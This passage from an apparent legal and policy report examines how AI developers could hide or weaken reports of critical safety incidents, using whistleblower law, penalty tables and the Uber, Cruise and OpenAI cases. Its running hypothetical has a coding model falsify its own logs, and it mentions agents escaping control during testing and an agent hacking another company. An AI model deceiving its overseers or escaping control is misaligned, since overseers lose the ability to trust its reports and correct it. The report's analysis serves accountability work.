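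It would probably lose. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a company generally has notice of a fact if the fact is material to an agent's duties and that agent knows it or has reason to know it. California's Civil Code has a similar rule for facts that an agent ought in good faith to pass on. If the engineer's job includes watching the coding model, Larkfield knew about the false logs on 1 March. It would not have known if the only witness had been a canteen cook, because the logs would not have been material to the cook's duties.

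As an exception, a court does not attribute an agent's knowledge to the company if the agent was acting against it, solely for his own purposes or somebody else's. A manager who hides an incident to protect a product launch is trying to help the company, so the exception does not apply. It might apply if the manager was the only person who knew and hid the incident because he was secretly working for a competitor. Even that would make no difference in Larkfield's case, because the engineer also knew and was loyal.

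Larkfield's better argument would be that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until somebody recognises the event as one, so the reporting period starts only then. A company could know that its model falsified logs without knowing that this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as the definition requires. A court might well reject this argument because it would reward companies for not investigating, but the statute does not settle the question.

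The necessary facts may also be spread across several people. For example, one engineer might know about the false logs, while a researcher on another team knows that the same model can attack power grids. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several cheques at once, each for less than the $10,000 reporting threshold. The court reasoned that a company could otherwise avoid responsibility by dividing knowledge among its employees.

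Other courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's guilty state of mind by adding together what innocent employees knew. That objection is weaker under SB 53 because its penalty section does not require the state to prove intent.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* leave less room for argument because they use a "reasonable belief" standard. If the engineer's knowledge counts as Larkfield's, and the facts she knows are strong enough to support a reasonable belief, it does not matter that nobody senior classified the event.

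Chemical regulation has a still clearer rule. American chemical companies must tell the Environmental Protection Agency about substantial risks from their products. Under the agency's guidance, a company obtains the information when any officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance obtains it. California should adopt the same rule for AI incidents. The reporting deadline would then apply even if a manager suppressed the information, and the rule would protect a company whose junior staff could not have understood what they saw.

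### Bans on gag rules

The chief executive's email also probably violates section 1102.5(a) of California's Labor Code. Employers and anyone acting for them may not adopt or enforce a policy that prevents employees from giving information to a government agency if the employees have reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of the law. The section also protects disclosures to supervisors and to colleagues who can investigate, so an instruction to keep an incident within the team could be unlawful too.

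Larkfield could object that it had not yet missed its reporting deadline when the chief executive sent the email on 3 March, so there was no violation to disclose. But the email forbids contact until May, well after the deadline. Larkfield may also have already violated SB 53 by departing from the incident procedures in its published safety framework.

SB 53 added section 1107.1, which covers contracts as well as policies. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken the law.

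The new section protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but it does not list Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports. An executive who barred staff from contacting Cal OES, but not the listed recipients, might not violate this part of section 1107.1. The executive could still violate section 1102.5, which covers disclosures to government agencies generally. Illinois, by contrast, includes its emergency management agency in its own list.

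A company might instead claim that details of the incident are trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply to policies that protect trade secrets, but section 1107.1 contains no such exemption. Federal law also makes people immune from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation. An engineer who sent the relevant logs to the Attorney General would be much better protected than one who posted them online.

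Section 1102.5(c) separately protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal activity. A Larkfield lawyer could refuse to write a memo calling the false logs a software error if she knew that the company would use it to avoid reporting. But in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that employees who rely on this protection must show that the activity would have broken the law, not just that they reasonably believed it would. If a court later decided that the incident fell outside SB 53's narrow definition, the lawyer might lose her protection for refusing. An employee who reported the incident, however, would need only reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation.

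Illinois bans gag rules in language similar to section 1107.1. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent ban. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees from retaliation for reporting or for refusing to take part in illegal conduct, but an employer who issues a gag order and never punishes anyone might not violate that law. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that no agreement or workplace policy can waive the rights it gives to people who report.

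The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a rule, Rule 21F-17, that forbids anyone to stop or hinder a person from communicating with its staff about a possible securities violation. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC did not know of any employee the warning had stopped from speaking.

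The rule is useful against broad orders such as "do not talk to regulators", but it protects only communications about securities law. It could cover communications about an AI incident if, for example, Larkfield had sold shares to investors while telling them its monitoring was reliable.

### What the company can be fined

The reporting laws impose very different penalties on companies that fail to report.

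| Law | Who can be fined | Maximum fine for failing to report | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General |
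| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Amendments lowered the maximum fines in both American laws. SB 53's maximum was originally $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original maximums were ten times higher than the amended ones, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

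All three state laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents but set no fine for those that don't. A start-up that had trained a model above the computing threshold but earned $400 million a year would have to report to California, but SB 53 would impose no penalty if it didn't. The Attorney General might still be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

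Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. A first late report would therefore probably lead to a fine of much less than 3% of turnover.

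### When an individual commits a crime

None of these fines falls on the executive who gave the order, but she could face punishment under other laws. Violating section 1102.5 is a misdemeanour in California, and an individual can receive up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. A prosecutor could in principle charge Larkfield's chief executive for silencing her staff, but could not charge her under SB 53 for the missing report.

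Several federal crimes involve concealment and carry much longer sentences. Each requires more than a failure to file a report with a state.

| Federal offence and maximum prison term | What prosecutors must generally prove | Why a missing state report may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructing an agency proceeding (18 U.S.C. 1505), 5 years | The person knew of a pending federal proceeding and corruptly tried to obstruct it | Cal OES is a state office, and there may be no federal proceeding |
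| Witness tampering (18 U.S.C. 1512(b)(3)), 20 years | The person threatened, misled or corruptly persuaded somebody, intending to keep information about a possible federal offence from federal law enforcement or a federal judge | Breaking SB 53 is not a federal offence |
| Falsifying records (18 U.S.C. 1519), 20 years | The person knowingly destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, intending to obstruct a federal matter, including one that had not yet begun | A company can fail to report without touching any record |
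| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001), 5 years | The person knowingly and wilfully lied about a material fact in a federal matter, or concealed it by a trick or scheme | The company has told federal officials nothing, and concealment generally requires a duty to disclose |
| Misprision of felony (18 U.S.C. 4), 3 years | The person knew of a federal felony, did not report it, and took an active step to conceal it | Failing to report under SB 53 is a civil violation, and silence alone is not an active step |

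An order to stay silent comes closest to the crime of witness tampering, because that crime can consist of persuading someone not to talk. But the withheld information must concern a possible federal offence. If Larkfield's model had deceived only Larkfield, there might be no such offence to report.

The same problem arises even when an AI agent hacks another company. Federal prosecutors convicted Uber's former security chief of obstruction and misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, after he hid a breach by human hackers. The main federal hacking law requires a person to have gained access intentionally, so if no human intended the agent's break-in, there might be no felony for an executive to conceal. Prosecutors could still charge her with obstruction or falsifying records if she deleted logs to mislead a federal investigation.

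A federal reporting duty would change this analysis. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the July draft of the bill that Representative Trahan is now rewriting, has its own definition of a critical safety incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, the bill would require a report to the federal government within 72 hours. A scheme to hide a reportable incident would then concern a federal matter and a federal duty to disclose, so prosecutors could more easily use the false statements law.

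A California crime fits a silencing order better than the federal ones do. Under section 387 of the Penal Code, managers can go to prison if they know of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice and fail to tell the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees within 15 days. They must act immediately if the risk of death or great bodily harm is imminent. The danger must create a substantial probability of death or serious injury and fall under a regulator the statute lists. A model that controlled factory robots unsafely might qualify, but one that falsified its logs in an office probably would not.

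Directors and officers can also face lawsuits from shareholders. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but according to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no system for learning about food safety problems. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case against the directors to proceed. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if the board had no way to learn about safety incidents, so they cannot always defend themselves by saying they were not told.

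### Whether hiding an incident saves money

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice that depends partly on the chance of getting caught and the size of the punishment. In a simple version for incident reporting, concealment pays when

*p × F < D*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the concealment, *F* is the fine, and *D* is what it would cost the company to disclose the incident.

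If disclosure cost Larkfield $50 million in delayed sales, lost customers and extra safety work, that would be about eleven hours of revenue for a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion. The break-even chance of detection is *D* divided by *F*.

| Fine | Amount | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None: the fine is always cheaper than disclosure |
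| RAISE Act or SB 315, one later violation | $3 million | None |
| RAISE Act before the cut, one later violation | $30 million | None |
| Article 101 at one tenth of the maximum | $120 million | About 42% |
| Article 101 at the maximum | $1.2 billion | About 4% |

Under SB 53, Larkfield would save $49 million by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU's maximum fine, silence would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above about 4%. The EU fine deters smaller companies less, though, because the maximum would be below $50 million for a provider with turnover below about $1.7 billion.

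This calculation is too favourable to concealment because it assumes that a company caught hiding an incident avoids the cost of disclosure. The incident usually becomes public, and the company then pays both that cost and the fine. If concealment only postpones the full $50 million, it saves money when *p × (F + D) < D*. The break-even chance of detection under SB 53 is then about 98%, so Larkfield would still gain by hiding the incident unless it was almost certain to be found out. The fine lowers the break-even chance by only about two percentage points, from 100%.

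One incident can also produce several violations. If Larkfield failed to report, ignored its own safety framework, misled the public about its compliance and left the incident out of a required risk summary, the Attorney General might seek up to $4 million, still far below $50 million. None of the three laws makes each day of delay a separate failure to report. New York and Illinois do charge $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement that identifies a developer and its owners, so their legislators evidently could have set a daily penalty for late incident reports too.

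Lawsuits under other laws could cost much more. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total just $400,000.

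However, courts can count violations very differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the company had sent a vast number of misleading communications. If an AI company repeatedly told customers its systems were under control while hiding evidence to the contrary, a court could count its violations in a similar way.

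The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could cost more than any fine. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The chance of detection also varies. In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the intrusion itself. After suing OpenAI, the Attorney General's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Any employee who knows about an incident could disclose it, so detection becomes much more likely as more employees know.

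The cost of lost trust is harder to estimate. Customers may forgive a company that promptly reports a failure but leave one that hid it, and a government may cancel contracts. Concealment can then cost more than disclosure would have. But a company about to raise money or launch a product may care much more about the next three months than about a possible scandal years later.

Larger fines would help. If the authorities detect one concealed incident in ten, a fine would have to reach $500 million to offset a $50 million disclosure cost in the simple calculation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. But very large fines for hiding known incidents would also give companies a stronger reason not to look for incidents, so legislators should combine them with minimum standards for monitoring and investigation.

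Even a fine that makes concealment unprofitable for the company may not deter the executive who decides whether to report. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive will receive a $5 million bonus if the product launches in May. The shareholders would pay the fine, perhaps years after she had left. She might order employees not to report even if the expected cost to Larkfield were far greater than $50 million, unless she thought she could lose her bonus or her job, or go to prison.

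## How senior managers can stop or weaken a report

Larkfield's chief executive gave her order in an email, which any investigator would ask to see. She had less conspicuous ways to keep the incident from the state, many of which look like ordinary management. Most of the evidence on how managers use these methods comes from cybersecurity and self-driving cars.

### Not looking for incidents

A company cannot report an incident that it never detects. A manager can make detection less likely, without ordering anyone to keep quiet, by cutting the monitoring budget, excluding internal test runs from monitoring, or having logs deleted automatically after a week. If nobody discovers the incident, the time limit for reporting it probably never starts.

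Decisions to limit monitoring or logging leave evidence, although investigators can't recover logs that the company never kept. Usually an engineer asked for the monitoring and a manager refused, so there may be a budget request or a message turning it down. A change to the log settings has a date and an author. If a large frontier developer promised the monitoring in its published safety framework, that promise is also on record.

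*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), an interview study of how lawyers handle data breaches, provides the closest evidence on how often companies avoid looking for problems. Several lawyers said they tried, before any breach, to prevent security assessments that made a client look bad. One who received a terrible assessment asked the security firm to leave it in draft. Most interviewees still doubted that companies would stop assessing their security, because finding a weakness before hackers do is worth more than avoiding an awkward document.

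This is only partly reassuring about AI. A company has a strong reason to find its own security weaknesses, because it is a victim when it is hacked. An AI model's failures may mostly hurt other people, which would give the developer less reason to look for them.

### Keeping findings out of writing

Once staff have found an incident, a manager or lawyer can ask them to discuss it only by phone. Schwarcz and colleagues mainly studied this kind of practice. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the specialists who work out how hackers got in. Twenty-three of the interviewees were lawyers, many from firms that insurers recommend to hacked clients. The researchers took notes instead of recording, which made participants uncomfortable, and sent everyone a summary of the findings for comment. They acknowledge that such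 interviews can show how a practice works but not how common it is.

All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. The practice seems to have spread after 2020, when a court ordered the bank Capital One to give its forensic report to customers who were suing it. One lawyer said that about 75% of his cases led to a written report before that ruling, and at most 25% have since.

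Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company had good security but had been unlucky than when the investigation had found serious negligence, so the worst failures are the least likely to be explained in writing. One lawyer said that some findings were "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing".

When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily. One told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out, because a plaintiff could later show, for example, that the company had received nine recommendations and followed three.

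These lawyers feared lawsuits, and the study does not show that their clients broke any reporting law. But the same habits would weaken an AI incident report. If Larkfield's engineers describe the false logs only by phone, whoever drafts the report must rely on notes and memory, and the state has no original findings to check the report against. Larkfield's own staff would also find it harder to check a year later whether they had fixed the problem. The remaining evidence would be indirect, such as calendar entries, an invoice for an investigation with no written findings, and the participants' memories.

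### Limiting who knows

Most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed restricted important discussions to a "control group" of the client's main decision-makers. The employees who knew most about the affected systems often had to leave a call as soon as they answered the lawyers' questions. Law firms give similar advice openly. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* tells companies to manage who receives updates on a breach and how. According to a summary by the blogger Dissent (2025), the firm recommends giving substantive updates by phone where possible, because emails are easy to forward.

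A small group is more likely to file a report with mistakes, because the people who could correct them never see the draft. It is also less likely to include somebody who will go to the authorities. Larkfield's engineer might assume for months that the company had reported the false logs, when in fact the control group had decided not to.

Secrecy of this kind is often legitimate, for example when a company has found an unfixed security flaw or suspects one of its own employees. It looks worse if the group leaves out people whose job is to decide whether to report, such as the general counsel. Investigators can often establish who was in the group from meeting invitations, file permissions and the recollections of people who had to leave the room.

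### Putting lawyers in charge

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers from compelled disclosure. In the United States, it can also cover communications with a consultant the lawyers hire to help them give legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Suppose Larkfield's engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the false logs are reportable. The state generally cannot demand that email, but it can demand the logs and ask the engineer what she saw and when. Sending an existing document to a lawyer does not make the original confidential, and privilege does not cover advice sought to commit a crime or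 fraud. Larkfield therefore could not refuse to file an incident report on the ground that its lawyers had run the investigation.

In practice, though, a regulator may struggle to find out what happened if the only clear account is privileged. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they often went to great lengths to limit what regulators received. One law firm never released documents and offered to answer questions orally instead. A regulator said he rarely obtained a forensic report and had mostly stopped asking for one. He added that a call with a company's technical staff was usually enough to establish whether the company had broken the law.

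How much a regulator learned depended on its power over the company. One lawyer always complied with requests from the SEC because his client would have to deal with the agency again. Many thought requests from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were not worth complying with, because they considered it either too short-staffed to prosecute or likely to punish a company however much it cooperated. A state insurance regulator usually got the information it wanted from the insurers it supervised because it could threaten to revoke their licences.

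Courts have become more sceptical of these claims to secrecy. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2021 case in which a court refused to protect a breach report because litigation could not have been the main reason for writing it. Wilson Sonsini describes another case, in which a hacked law firm had run two investigations, one for its business and one through its outside lawyers. The court still ordered the firm to hand over the outside lawyers' report. These rulings give plaintiffs and regulators access to more reports, but they also give lawyers a reason to make sure no report is written.

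Sharing a document is risky too. Morrison Foerster cites a 2023 decision in which a company lost protection for a full forensic report after disclosing a short one. A lawyer who refuses to give a regulator a two-page summary may therefore be trying to protect a much longer document from plaintiffs.

There is still a good case for putting lawyers in charge. They are the most likely to know that a reporting duty exists and when the report is due. Employees may speak more frankly if their words will not appear in a lawsuit. Early theories about a cause are also often wrong, and if an engineer puts one in an email, it might look like an established fact to a court or regulator. In one breach that a lawyer described to Schwarcz and colleagues, hackers had compromised the IT director's computer, and the chief executive immediately concluded that they had got in through it. Timestamps later showed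 that the intrusion had begun earlier.

These are good reasons for lawyers to direct an inquiry, but they don't justify ending it without written findings. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and suggest that specialist law firms may exaggerate this risk because it brings them work. They propose protecting a company's incident response from use in later lawsuits, whether or not the company hires lawyers. In exchange, the company would have to publish standardised information about what happened.

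A lawyer-led inquiry also leaves more evidence that it took place than a series of phone calls. The company usually signs a contract with the investigators, and in an American lawsuit it normally has to list the documents it is withholding as privileged. An outside investigator who cannot read the findings can at least see from the dates when the company began to take the incident seriously.

### Describing the event as something else

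A company can mislabel an incident even when it knows exactly what happened. An AI developer might do this by reading the legal definition of an incident narrowly. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had documents drawn up that described a crime as research.

*USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the federal appeals court's opinion on Sullivan's conviction, describes his dealings with the FTC while he worked at Uber. In 2014 a hacker stole data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers, and the FTC began investigating the company's security. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on computer crime, in 2015. He gave a presentation to FTC staff, testified about how Uber encrypted its data, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency.

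In October 2016 hackers breached Uber again by almost the same route. They found login keys in code that Uber kept on GitHub, a site where developers store software, and used them to download the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

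Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign non-disclosure agreements. Uber had a bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. The agreements described the theft as research under that programme and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data.

Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, but he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial evidence, he told a subordinate to keep the information tightly controlled and that the story outside the security group was to be that the investigation did not exist.

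The secret lasted about a year, until Uber got a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. In autumn 2017 Sullivan told him about the hack, but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data and left out how much Uber had paid. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with more reporting obligations.

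A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision for concealing the hack. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, leaving no felony to conceal. The court disagreed because access is authorised only if hackers have permission when they get in.

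Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the jury might have convicted him just for staying silent. The court did not decide whether silence alone would have been enough. Both sides accepted that Uber had a duty to disclose, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break such a duty can be guilty even without a duty of his own. The court was certain that any jury that convicted Sullivan must have found that he wilfully caused Uber to break its duty. An AI executive who blocked a disclosure that her company owed to a federal investigation could face the same argument.

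The court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. Sullivan then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. He argued that the judge should have told the jury explicitly that it had to find a connection between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The United States (2026) filed a brief opposing his request.

The instruction to the subordinate probably helped keep Uber's staff quiet, but it took the misleading account to deceive the FTC and silence the hackers. That account also gave prosecutors much of their evidence. They had the agreements, which the hackers signed first with pseudonyms and later with their real names. They could also show that Sullivan's team knew news of the breach would "play very badly" after what Uber had told the FTC about encryption. If Sullivan had done nothing, prosecutors would have found it harder to prove that he knew what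 he was hiding.

### Reporting part of what happened

A company can also file its report on time and leave out the worst fact. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

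Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what the company gave the agency:

| When | What Cruise provided | Whether it disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
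| 3 October, morning | A spoken summary by videoconference | No |
| The same call | A video of the crash | No: technical problems stopped that part from playing |
| 3 October, afternoon | A written report, which had to cover events after the crash | No |
| The same day | A copy of the video | Yes |
| Ten days after the crash | A further written report | No |

NHTSA therefore had the evidence within a day, but both written reports left out the dragging. An official who trusted the reports would have had no reason to watch the video closely.

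The omission became public through another regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from a different government agency and had not received the full video from Cruise until 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video on 3 October. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators. Staff had planned to show the video without explaining it, and when it failed to play properly, nobody described the missing part. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them.

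Ten months later Cruise admitted a federal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually.

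The difference between the two accounts is a reason to be cautious about inquiries that a company commissions into itself, even thorough ones. This inquiry was still useful. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings and for sharing some privileged documents under a limited waiver. Privilege belongs to the client, so a company that wants to cooperate can waive some of it.

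Regulators also penalized Cruise. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*. The California Public Utilities Commission was considering a fine of up to $1.5 million when Cruise offered to pay $75,000, Fortune (2024) reported. They settled that June for $112,500.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise could no longer run driverless taxis in California, most of its leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its workforce. An AI developer doesn't need a licence to run a model in California, so the state could not respond to a misleading incident report by taking one away.

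Neither account describes an order to conceal the dragging. The omission was shared by dozens of people who knew about it, each of whom could assume that the video or a colleague would disclose it. Such partial reporting is harder to prevent than a gag order, because it requires no instruction that an employee could refuse. It also leaves unusually clear evidence. Once NHTSA had both the video and the written reports, anyone who compared them could see what was missing.

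### How often staff are told to stay quiet

Court cases show how a few companies hid incidents, but not how many others tried. The best available figures come from surveys by security vendors, which benefit from publicity about hidden breaches.

The newest survey is Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026). Between April and June 2026, the market research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,201 IT and security professionals for Bitdefender at companies with at least 500 employees. The sample was evenly divided between France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, the UK and the US. Among those who had experienced a security incident or breach in the past year, 55.2% said they had been told to keep it confidential even though they believed the authorities should have been informed.

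The 55.2% figure covers only respondents who had experienced an incident. They made up roughly half the sample, according to Sussman (2026) in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, an article on Bitdefender's own site. The figure therefore represents about 330 people, or a little over a quarter of everyone surveyed.

The respondents believed that the breach should have been reported, but the survey did not establish whether any law required it. An instruction to keep the breach confidential could mean never telling the regulator, or saying nothing until the lawyers have finished. The published results also do not show who gave the instruction or whether the company reported the breach later.

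Bitdefender's 2023 result of 42% is not reliably comparable with its later results of 57.6% in 2025 and 55.2% in 2026, although Bitdefender presents them as a trend. Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023) reports that the first survey had about 400 respondents, all from companies with at least 1,000 employees, and included Spain but not Singapore. In that survey, 30% said they had kept a breach confidential, so some of those told to do so may not have complied.

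The country figures are also unstable. Bitdefender's *Survey of 1,200 Security Professionals Finds Over Half Pressured to Stay Silent* (2025) gave Singapore the highest rate, at 75.7%. A year later, Singapore's rate was no higher than 57.2%. Corporate culture is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the drop probably comes mostly from how the surveys were done. The 2026 survey had only around 100 respondents per country whose organisations had been breached, and the 2025 percentages may have been calculated from a different group.

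A second vendor's survey asked a different question and found less pressure. In mid-2024, the security software company Splunk (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 500 chief information security officers and other security leaders in ten countries. Of these, 21% said they had been pressured not to report a compliance issue. A compliance issue need not be a breach, and security leaders may give such instructions more often than they receive them. 59% also said they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored compliance requirements, though this is much easier to say in a survey than to do.

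Taken together, the surveys indicate that pressure to stay silent is probably not rare in corporate security, but they don't show how often it stops a legally required report. None of them covered AI safety incidents specifically.

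## What AI companies have disclosed, delayed and withheld

Much less is public about how AI companies handle incidents than about how Uber and Cruise handled theirs, and most of what is public is still in dispute. None of the best-known cases proves that an executive ordered staff to withhold a legally required incident report. OpenAI has admitted that it once used contracts to keep former employees quiet, and that it did not warn the police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting. California alleges that OpenAI has withheld the details of more than 80 incidents from state investigators, but OpenAI denies stonewalling them.

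Each case raises the same four questions: whether the law required a report, who decided what to disclose, whether anybody told staff to stay silent, and whether the account is an allegation, an admission or an established fact. OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because journalists and attorneys general have examined it most closely, so its competitors may be no more open.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

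Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company's profits they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign when he left that spring, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had included a provision for cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity and bore Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of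 them from the ban on criticism.

OpenAI has admitted the terms, but what Altman knew is disputed. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had lied to employees about his knowledge and involvement. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. Altman's signature shows that he approved the 2023 documents, though executives often sign long documents without reading every clause.

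In July 2024 whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which the office of Senator Chuck Grassley gave to the Washington Post. They alleged that the agreements:

- made no exception to the ban on criticism for employees who reported securities violations to the SEC;
- required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
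- made employees give up the rewards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

Of these cases, the consent requirement comes closest to a written internal order. If OpenAI used such a term, an engineer would have needed the company's permission before telling a federal agency about a dangerous model. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids such a requirement for reports of securities violations. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its departure process.

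These agreements could not have blocked a mandatory AI incident report, because none of the reporting laws applied yet. But they could have discouraged voluntary reports from former employees, who were otherwise unusually free to speak because they couldn't be fired.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. A developer that put the alleged consent requirement into covered employees' contracts today would probably violate SB 53.

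### The decision not to call the police about a ChatGPT user

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

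Altman apologised to the town because OpenAI had not alerted the police when it first flagged the account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI said that the account did not meet its standard for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Lawsuits over the shooting claim that executives were protecting the company's image. No court has decided whether either explanation is right. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, from the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt.

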